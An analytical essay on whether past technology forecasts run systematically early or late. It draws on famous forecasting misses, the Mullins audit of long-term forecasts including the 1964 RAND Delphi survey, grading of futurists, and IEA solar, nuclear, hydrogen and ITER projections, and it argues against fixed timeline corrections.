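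According to FlightGlobal, forecasts from a 1967 airline conference put the market for supersonic airliners at 1,250 aircraft between 1972 and 1978. Boeing was so convinced that supersonic travel was coming that it expected its new 747 to end up carrying freight, and made it wide enough for two shipping containers side by side. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, so the forecasts were about four years too early on the start of passenger service, but they were far too high on the number of aircraft. Just 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Soviet Tu-144 had only a short career.

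The American rival never flew. Its programme director, Magruder (1971), said in February 1971 that it was eight years from commercial use, and Congress cancelled it the next month. Strictly, his forecast is censored, with a ratio of at least 6.9 by 2026. But treating the aircraft as merely late understates the error, because it will never enter service.

### Combining the ratios

Among the too-late forecasts, Rutherford's has no ratio and the newspaper's was a joke. The other two, 0.04 and 0.2, have a geometric mean of 0.09. Someone who learned only from these would divide every forecast wait by eleven, a much larger correction than "halve your timeline". The Go forecasts alone come close to supporting halving, since Coulom's 0.2 and Hsu's 0.85 have a geometric mean of 0.41.

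For the four forecasts that were too early, the geometric mean of the ratio of actual to predicted wait is at least 4.2. This is a minimum because two of the events haven't happened yet. Someone who learned only from these four cases would multiply every predicted wait by at least four.

The six usable ratios in the table have a geometric mean of 1.16. Applying that correction to the machine forecast made in 2026 for 2040 would move the date to 2042. But the scatter in log error is about 1.9, or a factor of more than six in either direction. If the true bias and scatter were this size, a correction would have to be estimated from more than 160 independent cases to reduce expected error. These six aren't fully independent, since two come from the same lecture.

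The average also depends heavily on which stories you include. If you add the newspaper's forecast of a million years, the geometric mean drops from 1.16 to 0.12, so the implied correction changes from adding a sixth to dividing by eight.

Sceptics sometimes give dates that are too early. People have repeatedly forecast that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by dates that passed while the number kept growing. These forecasts were too early because they predicted the end of a trend and underestimated progress. A correction that halved the predicted waits would have made the errors worse.

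### How misses become famous

Collecting only large errors can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose a thousand forecasts are unbiased and their natural-log errors have a standard deviation of 1. About 83 of the events will arrive in less than a quarter of the forecast time, and about 83 will take more than four times as long as forecast. The geometric mean ratio of actual to forecast time is about 0.16 in the first group and 6.3 in the second. Two people could each collect 83 genuine examples from the same record and infer opposite corrections.

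Published collections of failed forecasts often lean one way. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* opens with Lord Kelvin's claim that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, followed by predictions from the New York Times and Wilbur Wright. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, part of an online collection of failed AI forecasts, has an entry for the chess prediction. A reader would learn to shorten forecasts from the first collection and to lengthen them from the second. A comment on *Futurism’s Track Record* warns that unless you choose past predictions systematically, you may end up studying the ones that were right or spectacularly wrong.

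Forecasts also change in the retelling. Big Think turned Coulom's reluctant guess into a prediction by "experts" that computer dominance in Go was at least ten years away. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* has Simon predicting that a computer would beat "a grand master", while *ComputerChess History* has him predicting that machines would defeat all humans. Computers were beating grandmasters by the late 1980s, so the "grand master" misquotation lowers Simon's ratio from 4 to about 3.

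Some famous forecasts may never have been made. There is no good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". The likely source is a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son said IBM had expected a sales trip to bring in five orders for a new model and had received 18.

Sceptics who turn out to be dramatically wrong make good stories. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) introduces the first reactor with Rutherford's dismissal, which Szilard took as a personal challenge, and then moves to Enrico Fermi's success under a Chicago grandstand nine years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, is part of the current debate about AI risk. It retells an episode in which Fermi first dismissed the chain reaction with "Nuts!" and then explained that he meant a 10% chance. Fermi's estimate could have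 been reasonable, since about one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, but readers may take him for another refuted sceptic.

Sceptics who turn out to be right get less attention, and anthologies of bad predictions leave them out. In 1968, soon after Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast expired, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within the next ten years. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* describes how he won the bet in 1978.

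A promise can also fail without ever visibly missing a deadline, especially if the forecaster keeps moving the date. Luu tracks the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that life expectancy would start rising by more than a year every year. In 2001 Kurzweil expected this within ten years, but by 2016 his date was 2029, thirteen years away. Bhabha kept to his date, which makes his failure much easier to score. When a reporter asked him at the next conference how long fusion would now take, he replied "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

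### What a single case can show

*The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the American programme, traces the mistaken forecast for the aircraft to assumptions about economics and noise. President Kennedy's 1963 proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme. The aircraft then grew to more than twice its planned maximum weight, and its expected sonic boom also grew.

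The government had already tested how people would react by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months in 1964. The booms were weaker than those the final design would have made, yet at the end only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land. It banned commercial jets from making such flights in 1972.

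This history suggests checking whether the market expected in later forecasts depends on permission that the public may refuse. But it gives no reason to multiply other forecasts by 5.4. The programme was wrong about how many aircraft airlines could profitably fly, and a longer wait would not have corrected that error.

A plausible explanation for some missed forecasts can imply the wrong direction of error for others. Conversable Economist suggests that the most expert and imaginative people may be so excited about their field that they understate its difficulties. That fits Simon, Newell and Bhabha, who predicted dates that were too early, but not Wright and Coulom, who were also leading experts in their fields and predicted dates that were too late.

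Researchers audit whole collections of forecasts because the ones people remember can't show how often, or by how much, experts err in each direction. Bhabha's argument shows the danger of relying on one case. He acknowledged that the technical problems of fusion were formidable, but pointed out that fission had gone from Fermi's first reactor to electric power in less than 15 years, and he expected fusion to move at a similar pace.

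## Audits of large collections of old forecasts

Famous misses are a biased sample of old forecasts. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking every checkable forecast in a set of old documents against what happened. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, did this for 16 documents and concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. If so, no fixed correction would improve long-term forecasts in general. But she could calculate timing errors only for events that had happened, so her timing results leave out 44% of the forecasts she analysed.

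### The Mullins audit

Open Philanthropy commissioned the audit from Mullins's team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology and chose the 17 documents. One had no forecasts of its own. The other 16 include a 1964 survey of experts by the RAND Corporation, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967), the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies of space technology and several United Nations projections. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead.

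The team extracted 769 forecasts, judged 761 clear enough to assess, and established the outcomes of 435. They removed 12 with timing errors of more than 23 years, which left 423 for the statistical analysis. Only 128 of the 435 were about technology, while 135 were about population and 91 about the economy, so a result for the whole collection may not hold for technology.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast span on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to happen within it.

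By this standard 36% of the forecasts succeeded. The rate was 49% for forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends and 17% for expert judgement, but some of the trend forecasts were very easy. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which had 19 successes in 28 forecasts, predicted that spacecraft radars would be used to study hurricanes sometime between 1975 and 2000.

Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that every event happens within 59 years of the forecast and that each year is equally likely. She concluded that all the forecasting methods beat guessing, including expert judgement, which succeeded 17% of the time. But her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, so finding that expert judgement wasn't significantly worse doesn't show that it was better.

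### Events without a date

To find the direction of the errors, Mullins subtracted the year forecast for each event from the year it happened. Her team had dates for 236 events, which on average happened about one year sooner than forecast. The table gives the results for the five main methods.

| Method | Forecasts analysed | Dated events | Share without a date | Average timing of dated events |
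|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | 58 | 19 | 67% | 6.3 years sooner than forecast |
| Scenarios | 128 | 64 | 50% | 0.8 years sooner |
| Models | 107 | 63 | 41% | 1.4 years sooner |
| Numerical trends | 78 | 52 | 33% | 0.6 years later |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | 31% | 0.4 years sooner |

Not all the undated forecasts can be counted as too early. Under the audit's rules, the team did not look for a date when someone wrongly forecast that a situation would continue. Other forecasts have no date because they were too low. In 1990 the UN forecast that North American output per person would be $17,780 in 2000. Output was already above $23,000 in 1990 and never fell to the forecast level.

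The scoring rules also produced some errors close to zero. If a forecast gave a range, the team measured the error from its midpoint. NASA expected smaller and more efficient satellite electronics between 1975 and 2000, a range with a midpoint of 1987.5. The forecast held throughout the period, so the team chose 1988 as the date it came true and recorded an error of half a year. Kahn and Wiener forecast that 58% of the world's people would be Asian in 2000. The share was already about 58% in 1967, and the team recorded an error of zero.

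Removing the 12 outliers also changed the average. Nine of those events came sooner than forecast and three came later. With them included, events came 1.8 years sooner than forecast on average, instead of one year. But five of the 12 had happened before they were forecast, including a "light-weight rocket-type personnel armament" that experts in 1964 expected by 1984. The team dated it to the bazooka of 1942. The experts presumably had something else in mind, so the 42-year error is weak evidence of how well they judged timing.

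The finding that errors balance is fairly weak because it covers only events that happened, the rules used pull some errors towards zero, and most of the forecasts weren't about technology.

### The 1964 expert forecasts

The expert-judgement row shows the effect of the missing dates best, because most of its forecasts concern new inventions. Almost all of its 58 forecasts come from Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, published by RAND in 1964, though one seems to come from a US intelligence report of 2000. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They had 82 respondents, about half of them from outside RAND.

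The 19 dated events came an average of 6.3 years sooner than forecast. Someone who saw only these cases would conclude that experts set their dates too late and would shorten a 20-year forecast to about 14.

The other 39 forecasts have no date. At least 25 of them were about something new that still hadn't happened when the team checked between 2015 and 2018, so the rule about continuing situations doesn't explain most of the missing dates. Gordon and Helmer's experts expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, and people on Mars, fusion power and a universal language by 2000. They also expected robots to collect refuse by the 1980s or 1990s.

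These are censored forecasts, so each gives a minimum error. The team checked the Moon base in 2017, which makes the 1984 forecast at least 33 years too early. The minimum errors of the 25 forecasts average 25 years. Adding them to the 19 dated events reverses the result:

| Forecasts counted | Number | Average timing |
|---|---|---|
| Dated events only | 19 | 6.3 years sooner than forecast |
| Dated events and all 25 events that had not happened | 44 | at least 11.6 years later |
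| The same, without eight forecasts about space | 36 | at least 8.2 years later |
| Dated events and the 11 clearest that had not happened | 30 | at least 4.9 years later |

The 11 clearest cases are those where the team recorded needing no interpretation to judge the outcome. Even if the 14 undated forecasts missing from the table had all been exactly right, the average for all 58 forecasts would be at least 8.8 years too early.

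The dated events alone therefore suggest shortening the forecasts, but the larger set suggests the opposite. A correction based on the dated events alone would have moved the forecast date of the Moon base from 1984 to 1978. Across the 25 events, the geometric mean of the ratio of actual to forecast waiting time was already at least two.

The average of 6.3 years is itself doubtful. Two of the 19 events are dated 1961, three years before the forecast. One was the arrival of small tactical nuclear bombs, and the other was the widespread use of "personality-control drugs", which the team dated from the registration of lithium in France. Without these two, the average falls to 4.3 years.

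Some of the other forecasts correctly described 1984. Gordon and Helmer's experts said that a universal satellite system would improve communication in that year. The satellite organisation Intelsat had achieved global coverage in 1969 and was still operating in 1984. Mullins's team scored the forecast as a failure because its date was 15 years too late, but the experts made no error if they meant "by 1984".

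The record still gives little support for lengthening today's forecasts. Eight of the 25 missing events depended on space travel continuing to expand at its 1964 pace, so they are nearly a single mistake. The other 17 come from the same panel in the same year, so they probably share errors too and should count as far fewer than 17 independent cases.

Some of the missing events may also never happen, and others have just been slow. In 2018 the team classed correcting hereditary defects by molecular engineering, forecast for 2000, as not yet possible. In 2023 regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. If that treatment counts as fulfilling the forecast, the waiting-time ratio is 1.6.

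### Audits that use a deadline

Fye and colleagues (2013) and an earlier report by Mullins (2012) describe audits that Mullins's firm carried out for the US Department of Defense. The audits covered only technology forecasts, including short-range ones. Forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate.

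In the 2018 audit, by contrast, the success rate hardly changed with forecast length: 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. The audit had no short forecasts for comparison, and the 30% rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so similar success rates don't mean similar errors in years.

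Other auditors have checked whether the predictions on a list came true by a single deadline. Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had considered likely by the end of the century. About 80% of those in computing and communication had arrived in time, compared with less than about half of those in other fields. Mullins's team also used Kahn and Wiener's book but chose different forecasts, many of them about population and income. They required the timing to be right within 30%, and only 12 of the 32 forecasts succeeded.

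When all the predictions in an audit share a deadline, every one that fails was too early. One that succeeds may have come true a year or thirty years before the deadline, so the audit can't show how many forecasts were far too late. Albright's results suggest that different fields need different corrections. Moving every date later would have helped many of the predictions outside computing, but most of those in computing had already met the deadline.

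In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed what several authors in the 1990s had expected of military technology by 2020, and found the accuracy "respectably high". As with Albright's list, a good score at one date doesn't show how much earlier each technology arrived. Kott and Perconti also warn that assessments by different groups are hard to compare if their methods differ, which applies to every success rate quoted here.

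The UK's Technology Foresight programme ran a Delphi survey in the mid-1990s, and a later assessment found that most of the forecast dates it checked were too early. That matches the fuller count of the 1964 survey. But both surveys asked experts about lists of possible inventions, and some items on any such list will never be built.

### Grading individual futurists

Luu took his first group of forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them himself. Most did very badly. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. He then added people he remembered as having good records, which makes the comparison between the groups less reliable. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%.

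Caplan's score shows why a hit rate should be read alongside a measure of how difficult the predictions were. According to Luu, Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made bad ones. Someone who predicts only that unlikely things won't happen soon can be right every time without knowing when anything will happen.

A forecaster's hit rate also depends heavily on who grades the predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and put the accuracy at 7%.

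Luu's explanation for Kurzweil's failed forecasts implies that most of them gave dates that were too early. Kurzweil assumed that progress in almost every field would be exponential or faster, and he rounded figures up to fit. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Halving the time Kurzweil expected developments to take would have made this kind of error worse.

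Correcting the growth rate would have dealt with the cause more directly than lengthening every predicted wait, but even that correction would fail when a trend stops. Luu says that another futurist, Alvin Toffler, tended to declare a trend important and lasting just as it was about to end.

### Can old forecasts support a rule?

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 audit for Open Philanthropy and was disappointed by what he could learn from it. His review lists seven problems that affect this audit and the others he found.

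The first is vague wording. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer's experts expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet could fit this description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecast could therefore be on time or more than a decade too early. Even when a forecast is precise, the facts needed to check it may be missing. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's team had to estimate the actual number from data for other years.

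When forecasts don't state probabilities, an audit can make a good forecaster look biased. Mullins's team treated "likely" and "probably" as meaning more than 60%, and then scored the forecast as if it said the event would happen. Suppose a forecaster says that 100 inventions will probably exist by 2000, and means a 70% chance for each. If those chances are right, about 30 of the inventions won't exist by then. An auditor who treats 2000 as a deadline will find about 30 forecasts that were too early and none that were too late, even though the forecaster isn't biased.

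Muehlhauser also objects that there is usually no baseline, such as a simple trend line or a poll of educated people at the time, to show how hard the forecasts were. He is not convinced by the random-guess comparisons in the audits by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins. In most of the exercises he looked at, nobody seems to have planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. The studies were also not designed as experiments, so a difference between two methods may have come from different forecasters or different questions.

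Finally, he questions whether old results apply to new forecasters. Many of his colleagues start from base rates and have practised matching their stated confidence to how often they are right. Their bias may be quite different from that of a RAND panel in 1964, so even an exact measurement of the panel's bias might not apply to them.

These objections make it hard to estimate the size of a typical bias, but they are a weaker defence of a universal rule such as "halve every timeline". Such a rule should work on any large collection of forecasts, and a few clear outcomes can count heavily against it. Muehlhauser accepts that a vague forecast can still be judged if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. The 1964 forecast that people would land on Mars by 2000 was wrong on any reading, and halving its timeline would have put the landing even earlier, in 1982.

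Doubling every predicted wait fails on the same panel's other answers. The experts expected a world population of 4.3 billion in 1984, but it reached that figure in 1979. Doubling their 20-year wait would have moved the date to 2004, when the population was more than six billion.

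## Energy projections compared with outcomes

Energy agencies project the same quantities every year in well-defined units, so you can estimate a bias from early editions, apply the correction to later ones, and see whether the error falls. You can't run this test on a single panel from 1964. The best known series is the World Energy Outlook of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that is separate from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. pv magazine describes a study at LUT University in Finland that reviewed every Outlook published from 1993 to 2022.

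Energy projections have had large errors in both directions. Solar power has mostly grown faster than projected, while nuclear power, carbon capture, green hydrogen and fusion have mostly progressed more slowly.

### Solar capacity

The IEA's 2010 Outlook projected that global solar capacity would reach 180 gigawatts (GW) by 2024. Capacity reached that level in January 2015, which gives a waiting-time ratio (actual wait divided by projected wait) of about 0.3. Anyone could have calculated this ratio before the 2018 Outlook appeared, so that edition can be used to test a correction based on it.

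Even in its least favourable scenario, that edition projected that solar capacity would overtake that of every other source except gas by 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018). Multiplying the 22-year wait by 0.3 moves the date to about 2025. By the end of that year the world had 2.9 terawatts of solar, according to IEA solar programme market analysis manager de l'Epine (2026), and solar had passed gas as well. The correction was almost exactly right, and the raw projection was about 15 years too late.

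This is a small success for a fixed correction. It rests on only two projections, and critics of the IEA made the 180 GW figure famous because the miss was so large. But the errors did have a lasting cause. The IEA's main scenarios repeatedly projected that yearly installations would level off near their current rate, and in most years installations grew instead.

The same correction does badly on recent short-range forecasts.

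| IEA forecast | Figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: solar added in 2025 | almost 600 GW | 634 GW |
| Late 2025: solar added in 2026 | over 500 GW | 547 GW (estimate) |
| October 2024: renewable capacity added by 2030 | 5,500 GW | 4,600 GW (forecast of October 2025) |

The first two forecasts come from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, and the figures to compare them with come from Øvrebø's (2026) *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. If the forecast waits were still three times too long, the world would have installed 500 GW by late April 2026 and more than 1,600 GW by the end of the year. Instead, the IEA expects installations to fall by 14%, the first fall in over a decade.

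A one-year forecast is much easier than a twenty-year one, because many of the projects are already under construction. So the good recent results don't prove that the long-range bias has gone, but they do rule out applying a correction factor estimated from long-range projections to short-range ones.

Forecasters have also begun to lower their projections. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* reports the 900 GW cut shown in the last row of the table, which the IEA attributed mainly to weaker prospects in the United States and China. In August 2026, the research company BloombergNEF expected 649 GW of new solar that year, but by November it expected 556 GW. Raising the August forecast to correct for years of solar forecasts that were too low would have put it even further above the November one.

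China is the main reason. According to Øvrebø, market reforms there in 2025 forced solar and wind producers to sell their power on the open market for far less than before, and BloombergNEF expects China to install 37% less solar in 2026 than in 2025. Several other large markets are close to saturation, and solar plants there have to switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid.

The long-range projections in recent Outlooks can't be compared with outcomes yet. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*, report that the 2024 edition projects a quadrupling of solar generation by 2030. If the starting point is 2023, that requires growth of about 22% a year. Generation grew by about 27% in 2025, based on totals in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), so it may quadruple before 2030. But the IEA's newer forecasts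 show installations recovering to only 632 GW in 2030. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports a total of 3.6 TW for 2026 to 2031, or roughly 600 GW a year. Doubling that forecast would mean 1.2 TW a year, and de l'Epine thinks even 1 TW is out of reach until new markets develop in places such as Africa and Latin America.

Even the outcomes are uncertain by several per cent. The IEA put solar installations in 2025 at 605 GW in April 2026 and at 634 GW in November. Some countries report the panels' direct-current capacity, and others report the smaller alternating-current capacity that reaches the grid. TaiyangNews gives China's 2025 total as close to 370 GW, or a little over 315 GW in alternating current. A difference of that size hardly matters when a projection is wrong by a factor of three, but it could reverse the sign of a one-year error.

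### The cost of solar and wind

Projections of solar's cost were less accurate than projections of its capacity. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, the combined models of the economy, energy and climate that researchers use to advise governments on climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

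At the average projected rate of decline, 2.6% a year, the cost would be 77% of its starting level after ten years, compared with 20% at the actual rate of 15% a year. At the actual rate, the fall projected to take ten years took about 19 months, a waiting-time ratio of 0.16. Someone who had halved the projected wait would still have expected the fall to take about three times as long as it did.

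The 2,905 projections are weaker evidence than 2,905 independent projections would be, because they all came from nine modelling teams in one comparison project and covered the same decade. If the teams' errors had a correlation of 0.5, nine teams would count as 1.8 independent cases.

Knowing the cause helps more than the number of projections does. Many of the models already used Wright's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles:

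cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

The experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, has been roughly 20% for solar panels. The modellers then added limits on how fast solar could spread and floors below which its cost could never fall. Without such limits, a model can build solar implausibly fast, because cheaper solar wins more of the market, which makes it cheaper again. Way and colleagues point out that these limits always push the results in the same direction, and that actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors.

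A forecast that underestimates deployment will overestimate costs, even if its experience rate is right. Solar energy has grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. At that pace, cumulative production doubles about every 1.9 years, and with a 20% experience rate, costs fall by 11% a year. If the world instead adds a steady 600 GW a year to the 2.9 terawatts it had at the end of 2025, the next doubling takes nearly five years and costs fall by only 4.5% a year. A modeller who wrongly assumes steady additions will expect costs to fall more slowly than they do. But if additions do level off, a modeller who extends the old cost trend will expect costs to fall faster than they do.

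*Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies showing that many solar and battery projections are still too pessimistic. This supports correcting models that keep the old floors and limits, but gives no reason to correct projections for oil or coal, where Way and colleagues say the same modelling groups do better.

Experts on wind power made a similar mistake and then adjusted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (Wiser and colleagues, 2021) found that costs had fallen much faster since 2015 than experts surveyed that year had predicted. By 2020, experts expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half of what the earlier group had expected. Adjusting the 2020 forecasts for the 2015 group's error would therefore correct twice for the same unexpected fall in costs. Policy has since set wind back. In 2025 the IEA's *Renewable electricity*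 cut its forecast for growth in American wind capacity by almost 60%.

### Testing a trend against experts

Forecasters can extend past cost trends instead of correcting expert forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compares expert surveys with four statistical methods, some of which relate cost to time and others to the amount deployed. It covers six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, from the European Union's research information service, CORDIS, reports that the statistical methods came closer to the costs observed in 2019.

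Both the experts and the statistical methods underestimated progress for most of the six technologies, so even the better forecasts were too late on average. But the longest forecasts covered only ten years, and all of them ended in the same year, so a single policy push across the energy sector in the 2010s could have caused most of these errors.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a trend model on a much wider set of 53 technologies. They hindcast, meaning that they went back to past dates, made forecasts using only earlier data, and compared them with what came next. The model is a generalised form of Moore's law. The logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

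log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

You estimate μ as the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it τ years ahead. If shocks in different years are independent, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term represents the build-up of new shocks. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend on only m years of data, and it dominates at long range. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times the yearly volatility for a one-year forecast, 7.7 times for ten years and 14 times for twenty. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows shocks in successive years to be related. Its predicted distribution of errors fitted the hindcasts well across many technologies and forecast lengths.

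The model contains no directional correction. It estimates the pace of change from the technology's own record, and its forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. For solar costs, this would have removed most of the error that a fixed factor was meant to correct. Way and colleagues mention a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010 and based on a simple version of Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any projection made at the time by the IEA or with an integrated assessment model.

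Way and colleagues use a version of Wright's law with error ranges. In earlier tests on 50 technologies, with about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors closely matched the ranges the method predicted. When Way and colleagues ran the method on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. But these forecasts used the actual amount deployed in later years, which a real forecaster wouldn't have known, so they show how well the method predicts costs when future deployment is already known.

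In most records, forecasting cost from production instead of time makes little difference. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods' errors nearly always have the same sign and a similar size, with the production-based method, Wright's law, only slightly more accurate. Agreement between the two methods therefore adds very little support to a forecast.

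These tests cover technologies that were improving. According to Way and colleagues, the great majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. A trend model can handle those too, if the forecaster uses each technology's own flat trend. It would be a mistake to apply solar's rate of cost decline, or a correction estimated from solar, to one of them.

Forecasters can also use past errors to decide how wide a forecast's range should be. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack et al., 2017) used the errors in earlier editions of the US Energy Information Administration's yearly projections to build ranges around its projections, then tested those ranges on later outcomes. A normal distribution fitted to past errors described the uncertainty better than the agency's own alternative scenarios did. This is good evidence for using past errors to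 widen a forecast's range, but not for raising or lowering its central estimate.

### Nuclear power, carbon capture, hydrogen and fusion

In the mid-1970s the IAEA expected the world to have more than 3,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual total that year was about 350 GW, and the 2026 total is only a little higher, so the waiting-time ratio is already at least 2. As with the supersonic airliner, a later date would not have corrected the forecast. Doubling the 26-year wait would only have moved the roughly tenfold overestimate from 2000 to 2026.

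Fast growth had made the nuclear forecasts look reasonable. Way and colleagues note that solar, wind and batteries have recently spread about as fast as nuclear power did in the 1970s, but that their costs have fallen steadily while nuclear's have risen. New reactors are still being completed late, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* gives as one reason for slower growth in nuclear output in 2026.

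Developers have often failed to complete projects for carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and factories so that it can be stored underground. In *What Went Wrong?*, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined 263 projects from 1995 to 2018 and found that developers had cancelled or suspended 43% of them, and 78% of the larger ones. Oil companies have used the technology commercially for 50 years to push more oil out of old fields, and Way and colleagues say its costs have not declined in that time.

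Announced dates for green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, were even less reliable. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) tracked 190 projects over three years and found that only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 was finished on schedule. Some of the rest was late and some will never be built, so multiplying the expected wait by a fixed factor can't correct for both. Developers may also announce projects to attract subsidies or partners before deciding to build, so an announcement is often more a proposal than a forecast.

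ITER, the international fusion experiment under construction in France, has a record of revised dates that suits a doubling rule unusually well.

| Schedule set in | Planned start | Wait | Start if the wait is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years | 2026 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years | 2028 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years | 2034 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years | 2044 |

After 18 years of work, the planned start was no closer. Doubling the forecast wait would have made each of the first three schedules more accurate, and doubling the third gives the same start year as the current plan. It's less clear whether to double the fourth, set in 2024, because the managers who set it knew about the earlier delays and changed the plan so that the machine would be more complete when it started. Doubling would help if they again allowed too little time, but it would add ten years of error if they allowed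 enough. Four schedules from one project aren't enough to show which is true.

A single correction calculated from several energy technologies is nearly useless. The two solar ratios are about 0.3, while the nuclear ratio and the ratio for ITER's first schedule are each at least 2. The geometric mean of all four is at least 0.79. Multiplying by 0.79 would shorten every forecast wait by about a fifth, which is far too little for solar and the wrong direction for nuclear and ITER.

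### Small mass-produced units and large construction projects

One popular explanation for this split is that technologies made of small, identical units beat their forecasts, while large plants built on site fall behind theirs. A manufacturer that makes millions of solar panels can test a change and copy it within months. A company that builds a few reactors over decades, each adapted to its site and regulator, has far fewer chances to learn, and one delay can hold up the whole plant. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* adds that smaller investments carry less risk for each buyer, so the technology can spread faster.

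If the explanation is right, it would justify two corrections in opposite directions. It deserves more trust if someone proposed it before the results were known.

The detailed versions of the theory mostly came after the outcomes were known. Malhotra and Schmidt published their classification of energy technologies by design complexity and need for customisation in 2020, when solar's success and nuclear's troubles were already familiar. The best early statement of the basic idea is *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?* (1976), in which the physicist Amory Lovins argued that small-scale technologies could be built faster than big power stations and would gain from mass production. He was right that big power stations would struggle, but he also projected that small-scale renewable sources would supply about a third of American energy by 2000, which was much too early. Adjusting his forecast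 for these sources upwards, as the theory recommends, would have made it less accurate.

Sievert and colleagues (2024) turned the classification into a forecasting method. They asked experts to rate the complexity and customisation of a technology's components, then used the ratings to choose a likely range of experience rates. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that when they checked the method against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. Experts are poor at guessing future prices directly, and may well do better when they judge complexity instead. But the experts already knew the history of the technologies in this test, and solar and wind inspired the theory. Forecasts for new kinds of geothermal plant, made now and scored in the 2030s, would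 be a fairer test.

Hydrogen is an awkward case for the theory, which seems to predict success because factories can mass-produce electrolyser stacks. The theory can explain either result if its defenders may choose which part of the plant matters after seeing the outcome. They can cite the stacks if hydrogen succeeds and, if it fails, the engineering needed on site, which may indeed be extensive. The choice also changes cost projections. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, even with the same experience rate, projected electrolyser costs differ materially depending on whether learning is assumed to spread between regions, designs and parts of the plant.

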